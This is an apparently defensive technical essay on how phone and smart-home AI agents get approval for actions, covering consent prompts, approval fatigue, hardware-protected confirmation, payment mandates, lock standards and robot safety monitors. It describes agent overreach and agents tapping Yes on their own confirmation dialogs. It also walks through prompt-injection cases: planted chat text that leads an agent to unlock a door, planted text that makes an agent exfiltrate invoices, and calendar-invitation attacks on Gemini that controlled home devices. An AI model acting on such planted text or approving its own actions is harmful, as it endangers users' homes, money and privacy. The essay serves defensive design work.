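In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that letting people set rules in advance didn't help. Participants, none of whom worked in software, wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that then went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133. The share of unrequested actions stopped was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who were asked every time, though the comparison was not fully random because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group.

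Hossain and colleagues looked instead at what an approval prompt contains. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem. Their best interface quotes the user's restriction and adds that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. It takes this from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

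Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence added about 8 points, but the interval ran from roughly 20 points better to 4 points worse, so this gain may not be real. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers. With the best interface, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and people rejected slightly more of the legitimate actions.

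People who tire of prompts turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A tired user can therefore turn a narrow approval into a standing one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a study of 12 people, that users may not realise their attention has slipped.

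Some researchers hope to predict a user's answers instead of asking. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed about 200 people to find out what influences their permission decisions, with the aim of automating them. Learning from past approvals works only if those approvals reflect the user's preferences. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may only reflect fatigue, in which case the system would learn to allow requests that users accepted because they were tired.

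### Criteria for asking

If attention is limited, the phone should save its questions for actions where the answer matters. Five criteria can help to pick them out:

- **Reversibility:** whether the user can undo the consequences. Moving a photo to the bin is reversible for a while, but deleting a message after Ana has read it doesn't make her forget it.
- **Disclosure to outsiders:** whether anyone new learns something about the user or somebody else.
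- **Money:** whether the action spends money or commits the user to paying later.
- **Physical effect:** whether something moves, opens, heats up or switches off.
- **Departure from the request:** whether the agent chose the action, its target or an important detail without the user having specified it.

If an action departs from the request, the user is more likely not to want it. The other criteria concern how much damage an unwanted action would do. A reasonable rule is for the agent to ask when an action departs from the request and meets at least one other criterion. The agent can then send Ana the arrival time without asking again, since the user has already requested that. It would have to ask before sending the address to the stranger and before unlocking the door.

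The model that has just read the chat should not apply this rule itself. One solution is Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the content the agent has read or its explanations. Text planted in that content therefore cannot influence the separate model directly. The drawback is that this model cannot tell whether the agent looked up a target or made it up.

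Even so, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged how much the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. An agent on a phone could make the same mistake with a request like "sort out dinner".

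### Hard cases

An agent on a phone should ask which contact the user means if more than one fits and the user's history doesn't settle it. Suppose the user knows two Anas, and the agent sends "Home at 7.15" to the wrong one. She now knows when the user will be home and perhaps that he is out. A filter that looks for sensitive content would let the message pass, because it contains no secret, costs nothing and moves nothing. The message may also appear to match the request, which did mention Ana, but the agent chose which Ana. Anthropic describes a similar case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. It treats the target as unauthorised because the agent inferred it. "Which Ana?" is also easier to answer well than "Allow this message?", because the user has to think about the recipient to answer it.

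The recipient is approved, but the attached invoices are forbidden because they fail the criterion of disclosure. Only someone who knows what is in the file can tell, so a check on the final step would miss the violation. The phone therefore has to track where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this and detected 89% of 120 violations in tests. The user is not asked about any violation the monitor misses.

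In Yan's study, the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Among participants who saw every action, 88% approved the call, but only 35% approved $12 of travel insurance and 32% approved a $25 lounge pass. This suggests that a price threshold would be a poor substitute for asking, at least for small sums, because most people objected to the cheaper purchase too. A user who knowingly accepts the airport call has authorised it, so some of what Yan counts as a failure to block overreach may have been a sensible decision.

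Suppose the agent wants to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. This is reversible in that the account stays the same, and nobody outside has learned anything yet, unless the model runs on a company's servers. Still, only 35% of the same participants approved. The rule above would not require the agent to ask, which seems wrong, because once the agent has read the transactions, they can influence or leak into any later message. The disclosure criterion should therefore cover sensitive data entering the agent's context when the user didn't ask for it, even if the data goes no further for now.

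### A worked example

This example uses assumed numbers to estimate how much selective questions could help. Suppose an agent carries out 1,200 actions a month (about 40 a day), 3 of which would be harmful.

If the phone asks for approval every time, the user soon stops reading the prompts and catches only 20% of the harmful actions, so an average of 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4 out of 3 get through.

If the phone prompts the user about only 60 actions, it needs a way to select them. Suppose the selection includes 90% of the harmful actions, or 2.7 on average, and the user, who now gets two prompts a day, catches 70% of those. This stops 1.89 harmful actions and lets 1.11 through, 0.81 because the user approved them and 0.3 because they were never selected.

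Suppose an agent attempts H harmful actions. If it asks the user about every action, the user catches a share a of the harmful ones, and H(1 − a) get through. If it asks only about selected actions, the selection includes a share s of the harmful ones and the user catches a share c of those, so H(1 − sc) get through. Asking selectively therefore lets fewer harmful actions through whenever sc is greater than a, whatever the value of H.

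| Assumption changed | Harmful actions let through with selective questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| The selection includes 50% of harmful actions, not 90% | 1.95 |
| The user catches 50% of those, not 70% | 1.65 |
| The user catches 20% of those, not 70% | 2.46 |

The result depends most on the assumption that people pay much more attention when they get fewer questions. If users still caught only 20% of the harmful actions they were asked about, selective questions would do slightly worse than asking every time, and even perfect selection would only do equally well. If attention does rise as assumed, selective questions would do better than asking every time even if the selection missed half of the harmful actions.

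The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. But with those rates in the example, 17% for selective questions and 5% for constant ones, 2.54 harmful actions get through with selective questions and 2.85 with constant ones, a much smaller gain. In Yan's study, people who got 10 prompts blocked no more than people who got 18, though this is a small reduction compared with going from 40 a day to 2. Hossain and colleagues' participants exceeded 70% with the best interface, but half of their prompts were about harmful actions. In the example, only 2.7 of the 60 prompts are, or 4.5%, so the user would still say yes nearly every time.

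A catch rate of 70% would therefore probably require better prompts as well as fewer. Users would have more time for better prompts if there were fewer of them. At 33 seconds each, 60 prompts a month would take about half an hour, while 1,200 would take 11 hours.

Flagging 90% of harmful actions looks more attainable, at least for coding agents. One stage of Anthropic's check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, while the complete check flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. The example falls between these results, since it assumes that the phone asks about 57 of the 1,197 harmless actions (4.8%) and misses 10% of the harmful ones. With the complete check's rates, the user would get about 7 questions a month, and 1.26 harmful actions would get through if he still caught 70% of those he was asked about.

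The phone could also refuse the 60 actions without asking. Only 0.3 harmful actions would then get through, but the agent would fail to do 57 things that the user wanted. That is too many for messages and bookings in general, but refusing without asking may be justified for a few kinds of action. For example, Anthropic's check never approves sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

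## Confirmation that software cannot fake

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it describes the action correctly and a person answers it. On a phone with an agent, either condition may fail.

An agent that can read the screen and send taps may be able to approve the confirmation prompts for its own actions. Suppose a smart lock's app displays "Unlock the front door?" with Yes and No buttons. An agent that tapped its way to this screen can also tap Yes, and the app will record that the user confirmed. The model doesn't have to be malicious to do this, since the dialog is one more step in finishing the task. Android can keep its own permission dialogs out of an agent's reach, but the lock app draws this dialog itself, so the agent can tap it like any other part of the app.

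Compromised software causes a different problem. Malware that controls the screen could display "Send your arrival time to Ana?" while it prepares a command to unlock the door. The user might read every word, press Yes and unlock the door.

### The two halves of a trusted path

A trusted path is a display and input channel between a person and a device that ordinary software can neither imitate nor alter. The protected display ensures that the person is shown the same text that the approval will cover, and the protected input ensures that only a person can give the approval. Malware could press an unprotected button itself, even with the correct text on the screen, and could use an unprotected display to mislead a person into pressing the button.

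The user's press must also be tied to the text on the screen. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*, which sets out the rules for phone makers, requires that the kernel be unable to interfere with the screen's content, the user's input or the connection between the two while the dialog is open. Without that connection, malware could apply a press meant for one text to another.

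Android's kernel cannot guarantee that a confirmation is genuine if an attacker controls the kernel, so the trusted path has to run through something beneath it, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE). Higher-level software still supplies the text to be confirmed, but the trusted path lets a person read that text before the TEE signs it.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google added such a path to Android 9. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, presented it as the first major interface of its kind in a mobile operating system. The proof is for a relying party, which is whoever will act on the approval, such as a bank. In an example from Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, the user sees a question like "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?" The app and the bank first set up a key:

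1. The app has the phone's hardware generate a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the hardware, which will use it only to sign text that a user has confirmed.
2. The app sends the bank the public key and a certificate from the hardware. The bank checks that the certificate comes from a source it trusts and that it marks the key as usable only for confirmed text.

Each payment then goes as follows:

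3. The bank sends the app a nonce, a random value that it will accept only once.
4. The app passes the question and the nonce to Android, which passes them to a program in the TEE called ConfirmationUI.
5. ConfirmationUI displays the question on the protected screen. It ignores all input for at least one second, so that a user who was already pressing something has time to react.
6. The user approves, which according to Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO* means pressing the power button twice.
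7. ConfirmationUI issues a token for the message, which contains the question and the nonce. The token allows KeyMint, the part of the TEE that manages keys, to sign the message.
8. The app sends the signed message to the bank. The bank checks the signature, the certificate, the nonce and the text, and makes the payment only if all four are in order.

The check on the text is easy to get wrong because the app can attach extra data that the user never sees. A dishonest app could display "$500" and attach a payment order for $5,000, and the signature would be valid for both. Google therefore tells the relying party to treat only the displayed text as confirmed. Its *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the relying party generate the expected sentence itself and compare it with the signed one.

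Other rules protect the screen and the button. A physical confirmation button must be wired so that no component Android's kernel can control is able to drive the wire. A phone may use touchscreen buttons instead, but the TEE must then take control of the touch hardware and clear its previous state. Notifications may not cover the dialog, screen-sharing software may not show or confirm it, and an incoming call that interrupts the dialog cancels it.

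Malware can still draw a convincing copy of the dialog, but it gains little, because a press outside the real dialog produces no token and the bank receives no signature. A compromised system can also block the real dialog, and the Android Open Source Project specifies that the phone must not issue a token in that case. The dialog does not keep the text secret, since Android handles the text on its way to the TEE.

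### Which phones support it

The Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL were the first phones to support Android Protected Confirmation, in 2018. Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023) announced a trial in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS would use it to confirm payments on a Pixel 6 or 7. Google also reported growing interest from other phone makers. But by January 2024 it was considering withdrawing the feature because so few of them had adopted it, according to *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024).

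In the Android code change *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, Johnson wrote that the feature requires a lot of device-specific display code in the TEE. Phone makers found this code expensive to maintain and could not share one implementation, and few app developers used the feature. Android's source includes sample code, but according to the documentation, in a copy kept by the phone company Unplugged, the sample provides neither a secure display nor secure input, so each maker has to build both.

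Google then reversed the change. In *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, Bires says the reversal fixes an "inadvertent partial deprecation", which leaves open whether Google still plans to retire the feature. The developer reference, last updated in February 2026, describes the feature without any notice of withdrawal. The Android Open Source Project shows that the interface is still in the source code of an Android 16 update, but phone makers may leave it out.

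The Pixel 3, 6 and 7 are therefore the best-documented cases. A build file for the Pixel 8's chip mentions the confirmation code, but that is only a hint that the phone supports the feature. Google's developer pages don't name any current phones. They have each app call a function to check whether the phone supports the feature, so a lock maker could not assume that its customers' phones do.

Johnson points developers to a more common substitute, a key that the hardware uses only after the user has authenticated, for example with a fingerprint. He acknowledges that this is less secure. The fingerprint shows that the right person was there, but ordinary software still draws the text that the person reads.

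### Apple's secure intent

Apple protects the button on far more devices. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that also handles Face ID and Touch ID. Every iPhone since the iPhone X has the link, as do every Mac with Apple's own chips and recent iPads and watches. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user confirms by pressing the side button twice. Apple designed the link so that even software running in the kernel cannot fake the press. On devices with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan counts as the confirmation.

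Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) explains that Apple did not use an on-screen button because it would be only as secure as the operating system. The text on the screen has the same weakness, since Apple describes a protected button but no protected display, and the request to press the button appears in the ordinary user interface. Malware that controlled that interface could show the user a false description of what pressing the button would approve.

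The protected button is still very useful when an agent runs on an otherwise uncompromised phone. The display is correct in that case, and the danger is that the agent will approve the payment by itself. Simulated taps cannot produce a double press of the side button. However, Apple names only two uses for the button, Apple Pay and pairing a Mac with a keyboard that has a fingerprint sensor. It does not describe a way for a lock maker to have the Secure Enclave sign a message about a door.

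### Presence and verification in passkeys

A passkey is a pair of keys that replaces a password. The website stores the public key, and the user's phone or a small security key holds the private one. To log in, the user has the device sign a random challenge from the website. The signed response includes two flags:

- User presence means that somebody interacted with the device, for example by touching a security key.
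- User verification means that the device also checked who it was, using a PIN, a fingerprint or a face.

A colleague who touches a security key left in somebody's laptop establishes presence but not verification. Checking for either can stop an agent that can only send simulated taps, provided the device requires a physical touch or a scan. If a password manager holds the passkey in software, the presence and verification flags depend on that software setting them correctly.

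Neither flag records what the user believed they were approving. The signature covers the challenge and the website's identity, but not the words the user reads, which come from an ordinary web page or app. A website could derive the challenge from the details of a payment, but the user would never see the challenge. The user also logs in just once, and an agent that works in the account afterwards can do whatever the session allows, much as it can after a session approval on Android.

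Protected Confirmation, by contrast, ties the approval to a text, but the steps above don't identify who presses the button, so a child holding the unlocked phone could approve a payment.

| Mechanism | Requires a physical act | Identifies the person | Protects the displayed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog in an app | No | No | No |
| Passkey, user presence only | Usually | No | No |
| Passkey, user verification | Usually | Yes | No |
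| Apple's secure intent with Face ID | Yes | Yes | Apple describes no such protection |
| Android Protected Confirmation | Yes | No | Yes, and the signature covers it |

Making a payment or unlocking a door may require all three. An app could come close to providing them by asking for user verification as well as a protected confirmation, though this would make the procedure slower.

### Signed payment mandates

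Payments are where companies have done the most to make approvals portable, so that a merchant far from the phone can check them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, for standardisation, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the user will pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, never a language model, to check the mandates.

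If the user is present, the merchant first signs the final checkout, including its items and prices. The agent passes these details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that shows them to the user and obtains a signature. Both mandates contain a digest of the merchant's checkout. If the agent swaps an item for a more expensive one after the user approves, the digests no longer match and the merchant must reject the purchase.

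The user can also approve a task in advance, with limits that a program can test. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent repeats its understanding of the request, the user authenticates, and the resulting open mandate records the conditions and the agent's public key. When the price falls, the agent signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant checks that the open mandate names this key and that the purchase meets the conditions.

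One of the protections against reuse is weaker because it relies on the agent to obey it, and the agent is the one participant that the protocol assumes may be hostile. To stop it from buying the shoes twice, the rule forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt. A company that receives both Payment Mandates could notice the second one if it keeps track.

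Where each key is kept affects what its signature proves. The merchant signs the checkout with its own key, and the agent needs access to the agent's key. The user's key matters most, but the specification does not require it to be in secure hardware. In AP2's *Core Concepts*, which describes an earlier version, the user signs "typically via their device". Kaushik similarly writes that Verifiable Intent, a companion system from Mastercard, links users to keys that are often anchored in on-device authentication. A verifier may also rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential, in which case the evidence of the user's approval is only as reliable as the provider.

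The Trusted Surface has the same weakness. It must not use a language model, so planted text cannot manipulate it, but the company that supplies the shopping agent may also supply the surface inside its own app. So although AP2 specifies very well what a merchant should verify, it leaves open whether the user had a trusted path. A phone maker could provide that path by displaying the mandate on a protected screen and signing it with a key that signs only text the user has confirmed there.

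### What a protected virtual machine isolates

Android also has a hypervisor, the protected KVM (pKVM), that isolates software but does not check actions. It can set up a protected virtual machine, a small separate system whose memory the rest of Android cannot read or change, even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. Android still decides when the virtual machine runs, and it carries data in and out of the virtual machine.

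Google lists pKVM under data protection, among the technologies that safeguard data for features such as Magic Cue, which offers the user suggestions unprompted. It rightly lists confirmation of purchases separately, under user control.

If a phone ran the agent's model in a protected virtual machine, malware elsewhere on the phone could not tamper with the model or read the group chat from its memory. Even with this isolation working as designed, the planted request to unlock the door would still reach the model as part of the chat, and the agent app could act on the model's reply and open the door, as it could with any local model.

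A protected virtual machine would be more useful for authorisation if it held the code that checks approvals, or the key that signs them. It would still need a screen and a button that the rest of Android cannot control. Johnson mentions that Google is exploring alternatives to Protected Confirmation that phone makers could afford, but does not name any. A shared program in a protected virtual machine seems plausible to me, since makers would not each have to write their own. The display and the button would still have to be wired specifically for each phone.

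### A signature that the front door can check

Protected Confirmation can work directly with a lock, because Google allows the relying party to be a nearby device connected over Bluetooth. The closest precedent involves insulin pumps. Danisevskis reports that the pump maker Insulet modified its system in a test environment so that the user confirmed the dose on the protected screen. US regulators had not cleared the pump for use in this way.

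For the front door, the screen should display something like "Unlock the front door at 12 Elm Road now?", which names the action, the door and the time. It should not add a reason, such as "Your cousin is outside", because the agent would supply the reason and the lock could not check it. An attacker could then use the agent to put a false reason on the one screen that the user has grounds to trust.

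The signature must come from a key that the phone's hardware will use only to sign confirmed text. The owner enrols this key when pairing the phone with the lock. It must be separate from the one the lock maker's app uses to connect, because an agent operating the app can use that connection. The lock must also restrict who can enrol keys, or an attacker could add their own phone.

When a request arrives, the lock issues a nonce that expires after perhaps 30 seconds. The lock opens only if the enrolled key made the signature, the nonce is unexpired and unused, and the signed text exactly matches the sentence the lock generates for this door.

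| Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent taps Unlock in the lock maker's app | The protected question appears, the agent cannot press the power button, and the door stays locked |
| Malware gets the user to confirm "Send 'Home at 7.15' to Ana?" and submits that signature | The text does not match, so the lock refuses |
| Malware submits a real approval from the night before | The nonce has expired, so the lock refuses |
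| The agent has the lock maker's server send an unlock command | The door opens, unless the lock demands the same proof from the server |

The last row is another case of complete mediation, because a signature protects the door only if the lock rejects every unsigned electronic command, including those from its manufacturer. Voice assistants already have PIN rules for some locks, but a lock that accepts either a PIN or a signature is only as secure as the weaker of the two.

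The home address is harder to protect this way, because the stranger's phone will accept the message without proof. The messaging service would have to require proof for every message or find a way to tell the agent's messages from the user's.

### Text that the user approves but does not understand

The hardware establishes that somebody approved a text, but a true text can still mislead. Danisevskis therefore went too far in writing that neither malware nor a compromised operating system can fool the user into authorising anything. An attacker could post in the chat, "I'm at the door with the dessert, can you let me in?" The agent proposes unlocking the door, the protected screen correctly describes the action, and the user presses the button because he believes that his cousin is outside. Every signature is valid even though the user was deceived. Similarly, showing Ana's number as well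 as her name helps only if the user recognises the number.

People may also press the power button twice out of habit, just as they click through other prompts. This approval fatigue is a reason to reserve the protected screen for a few serious actions.

The screen limits which actions those can be. Android's rules require the whole text to fit on it, and the phone must cancel the confirmation if it does not. A question about a door fits easily, but a contract, a large order or the attached invoices from the previous section would not. Some program would have to shorten them and decide what to leave out. A cryptographic digest would fit and would identify the document exactly, but a person could not tell from it what the document says.

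Accessibility is a more serious problem. Android makes the protected prompt fail if the user has accessibility services switched on, as a code change in e Foundation's copy of Android shows, and leaves the app to handle the failure. The prompt is meant to be out of reach of ordinary Android software, which includes screen readers. A blind user may therefore be unable to use the strongest confirmation the phone offers.

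The failure can also help an attacker. Many agents operate the screen through an accessibility service, so turning on such an agent may disable the prompt meant to restrain it. If the lock maker's app then shows an ordinary dialog instead, the agent can tap Yes. The lock should refuse the command, and its maker should offer a physical alternative, such as a keypad or key fob, for people who cannot use the protected screen.

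## Locks, vehicles, robots and actions triggered by sensors

When an agent's actions move or heat things, checking who authorised an action is separate from checking whether it is safe now. A signed approval can show that a lock's owner wanted the door open, but the owner may be far away and wrong about who is outside, so opening it may still be unsafe.

A safety interlock blocks a physical action in unsafe conditions, whoever requested it. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. Because the interlock does not check who pressed Start, a forged approval cannot bypass it, but a stranger can still use the oven when the door is closed.

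### What each check misses

The front door and a portable heater show how the two checks come apart:

| Command | Authorisation check | Safety interlock |
|---|---|---|
| The owner tells the agent to lock the front door at night, but the door is standing open | Passes | Blocks, because the bolt would extend into the air and the app would report a locked door |
| The agent unlocks the front door because of a message in the group chat | Blocks | Passes, because the door is closed and the motor works |
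| The owner turns on the heater from a train, not knowing that it has fallen over | Passes | Blocks, because a tilt switch cuts the power |
| A planted message turns on the heater in July and leaves it running | Blocks | Passes, as long as the heater stays below its temperature limit |

An interlock can respond only to what a sensor can measure. A cheap switch can detect that a heater has tipped over, but not that the person outside is a burglar. The owner can judge who should come in, but only from what they know when they give approval, and a heater may tip over an hour after they approve turning it on.

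An authorisation check normally finishes when the action starts, but an interlock has to keep working for as long as the heater is on. The interlock should override the authorisation, because the owner's approval does not make a fallen heater less likely to start a fire.

### An invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports successful attacks on home devices through Google's widely used Gemini assistants. The researchers used only their own accounts and surroundings. The attacker needs the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document containing planted text, which takes effect when the victim later asks the assistant about their schedule.

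Google had tried to stop an attack on one tool from spreading to others. The agent that read the calendar could not call the agent that controlled the home. But the calendar agent's output went back to a coordinating model that could call both, so the planted text still reached the home controls.

The paper analyses 14 scenarios, including deleted appointments, leaked emails and a video call that starts without the user's consent. Three of them concern the home. Nassi and colleagues rated the impact and likelihood of each scenario with a method adapted from a car security standard. The impact is the highest of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy). The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs.

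| Scenario | Safety impact | Overall risk | Risk re-estimated with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Turning on the lights | Moderate | High | Low |

The windows received the top rating because somebody could photograph the resident through them. The risk of burglary alone would have been rated "very high". Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

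The lower ratings in the last column are untested estimates. For the home scenarios, the six likelihood scores were originally 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, or "very likely". Nassi and colleagues assumed that, with a set of defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of processors, advanced expertise, inside knowledge and several months. This lowers the scores to 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, which is just inside the "unlikely" band that ends at 1.2. If the attacker needed less than a month to prepare, the average would be 1.33, and the risk for the windows would be high again.

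Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and described its response in June. It had added classifiers to filter out malicious instructions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and extended user confirmations to risky operations, including device control. Its staff reran the original attacks and many variations to test the changes.

Researchers at SafeBreach, a security company that had taken part in the original work, reported another attack to Google that August. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, the attack used notifications from ordinary messaging apps and could again control home devices. Google had already announced confirmations for device control, so either these did not cover the actions or the attack got past them. Google fixed the flaw in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers, and SafeBreach published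 the details in June 2026. In between, Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reported that a different company had found that a calendar invitation could make Gemini leak details of private meetings. That attack did not affect home devices, and Google has blocked it too.

Google has therefore closed each attack that researchers reported, but the assistant still reads text from outsiders and still has the home controls.

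Google protects the front door more robustly. It states on a help page that Gemini cannot perform some actions on security devices, such as unlocking a door. Instead, the phone opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it, and the user takes over there. This restriction would make the request in the group chat fail even if it completely misled the model, as long as no agent can operate the Google Home app by tapping.

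The restriction depends on the type of device, which does not always match the danger. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier version of the page, which gave gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors as examples of restricted devices. The examples did not include windows, although a burglar can climb through one on the ground floor. The same page allowed climate control. Google warns users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could injure someone, so a boiler needs its own built-in protection against overheating.

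### Permissions for whole devices

Smart-home platforms had trouble with broad permissions long before language models operated them. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined SmartThings, a Samsung platform that let outside developers write small apps for locks, alarms and other devices. According to figures from the paper quoted by Pindrop, a security company, 55% of the apps studied did not use all the rights that their requested capabilities gave them, and 42% received capabilities that they had neither explicitly requested nor used.

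Developers often could not avoid this, because SmartThings granted access by device. An app that only needed to lock the door at night was also able to unlock it. Unlocking a door by mistake can do far more harm than locking it by mistake, but a permission for the whole lock does not distinguish between the two commands.

The researchers also found a way to read and reprogram a lock's PIN codes. They told SmartThings in December 2015, and the method still worked when they retried it a few weeks before publication, according to the University of Michigan's *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016). SmartThings said at the time that it was working on long-term defences and reviewing its apps. The results are for a platform of ten years ago, but any system that uses a PIN as proof of a decision also depends on keeping the PIN away from the software that sends the commands.

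### What the receiving device can check

The lock itself is the last place where a check can stop the bolt from moving, and current standards require some checks there. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Specification* (2022) defines a common way for smart-home devices from different makers to communicate. A Matter device keeps a list of the controllers that may use it, such as a home hub, and each controller's level of access. The levels rise from viewing to operating, managing and administering. A controller needs at least the operating level to unlock a door.

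This is more specific than permission for the whole device, because a wall display could be allowed to show whether the door is locked but not to unlock it. But the list sets permissions for the controller, not for the source of the request. If the agent works through a hub with the operating level, the lock accepts the hub's unlock command whether the request came from the owner or the chat.

Some Matter locks can also require a PIN for remote operation. According to the rule reproduced in the documentation of matter.js, an open implementation of the standard, when this setting is on, every remote command to lock or unlock must include a PIN, and the lock must not grant access without one. When the setting is off, the lock still checks any PIN it receives. After too many wrong PINs, it ignores attempts for a while, so an agent cannot simply guess.

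A PIN checks the individual command, and it would stop the request in the chat if the owner alone knew it and typed it each time. But a hub may store the PIN. In *PIN support in Matter*, a user of the Homey hub asks its maker to let the hub send a PIN with its commands, because some locks require one to authenticate commands. This is convenient, but the PIN then proves only that the command came through the hub.

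The setting also exists only on locks that accept PINs over the network, and a controller with enough access can switch it off. The hub that set up the lock normally has administrator access, so an agent with unrestricted use of that hub could remove the PIN requirement and then send the unlock command. An agent's connection to a lock should therefore never include administrator access. Unlike a signed confirmation, a PIN does not specify the action the owner believes he is approving, even when he types it himself.

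In cars, the most detailed public example is Android Automotive, the version of Android that runs the car's own computer. Android Developers' *Car* lists separate permissions for controlling doors, windows, mirrors, seats and climate, among other things. Only apps that the car maker has signed or installed with special privileges can hold these permissions, so an ordinary downloaded agent cannot open the windows through this interface, though the maker's own assistant may be able to. The window permission covers every window, regardless of the car's speed or the weather.

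The Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* describes another check at a lower layer, in the Vehicle HAL, the component through which Android communicates with the car's internal networks. The Vehicle HAL can verify that messages come from a legitimate source and limit their types and rate, so that a malicious app cannot flood the network. Android Automotive also keeps apps that are not on an approved list from running while the car is moving. This rule depends on the car's state, but it is meant to avoid distracting the driver, and it applies to apps, not to particular commands.

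Robots often run ROS 2, open-source software in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. When its security features are on, each program has a certificate and a signed policy listing the topics it may send to or read from. The policy can stop a camera program from sending commands to the wheels. But the planner needs permission to send those commands, and the policy does not check the speed they specify.

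| Mechanism | What it checks about the controller | What it checks about the command |
|---|---|---|
| Matter access levels | Which controller it is and its level | The type of command |
| Matter PIN for remote operation | Nothing further | Whether this command includes a valid PIN |
| Android Automotive permissions | Which app it is | The class of function, such as windows |
| Vehicle HAL | Whether the source is legitimate | The type and rate of messages |
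| ROS 2 access policy | Which program it is | The topic, but not the values sent |

Apart from the PIN, all of these are standing permissions enforced close to the motor. They are well worth having because they stop anyone who isn't authorised to use the device. However, an authorised agent can become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its access, as easily here as on the phone. These controls also don't establish whether an action is safe, since a valid PIN will open a door even when there is a fire behind it.

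### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Cutting the power at the limit is enough for a heater. A moving machine needs earlier intervention, because it cannot stop at once. Runtime assurance is the usual name for a design with three parts:

- A complex controller does the work. It may include a language model, and nobody can verify everything it might do.
- A simple controller can do very little, such as brake to a halt, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.
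- A monitor decides which of them drives the actuators, the components that move or heat something.

The monitor lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still keep the machine within its limits. For a robot approaching a person, this means that the distance d must satisfy

d > vt + v²/2a

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.45 metres. At 2 m/s it needs 1.4 metres, about three times as much. The monitor has to take over before the robot gets that close, and it should add a margin for sensor error and for the person's own movement.

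This suits agents because the guarantee does not depend on the model. The robot will brake in time even if the planner misinterprets the request or follows a planted instruction. The monitor and the simple controller can be small enough to verify, like a reference monitor.

The design needs a simple, safe action, though, and some devices have none. Switching off works for most heaters, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause an accident. Locks are particularly difficult because a locked door can trap people and an unlocked one can let a burglar in. The monitor also depends on its sensors, so if they miss a person, the formula gives the wrong answer even when it is calculated correctly.

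Limits on a robot's motion still don't establish whether it is authorised to do a task. A robot could stay well within them while carrying the owner's spare keys to a stranger, if it moved at walking pace and braked for people in its way.

### RoboGuard

Limits on speed and distance also miss dangers that depend on the surroundings. Parking a robot in front of a door is harmless unless the door is an emergency exit and there is a fire. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes RoboGuard, a two-stage system that turns general rules into specific limits for the robot's surroundings.

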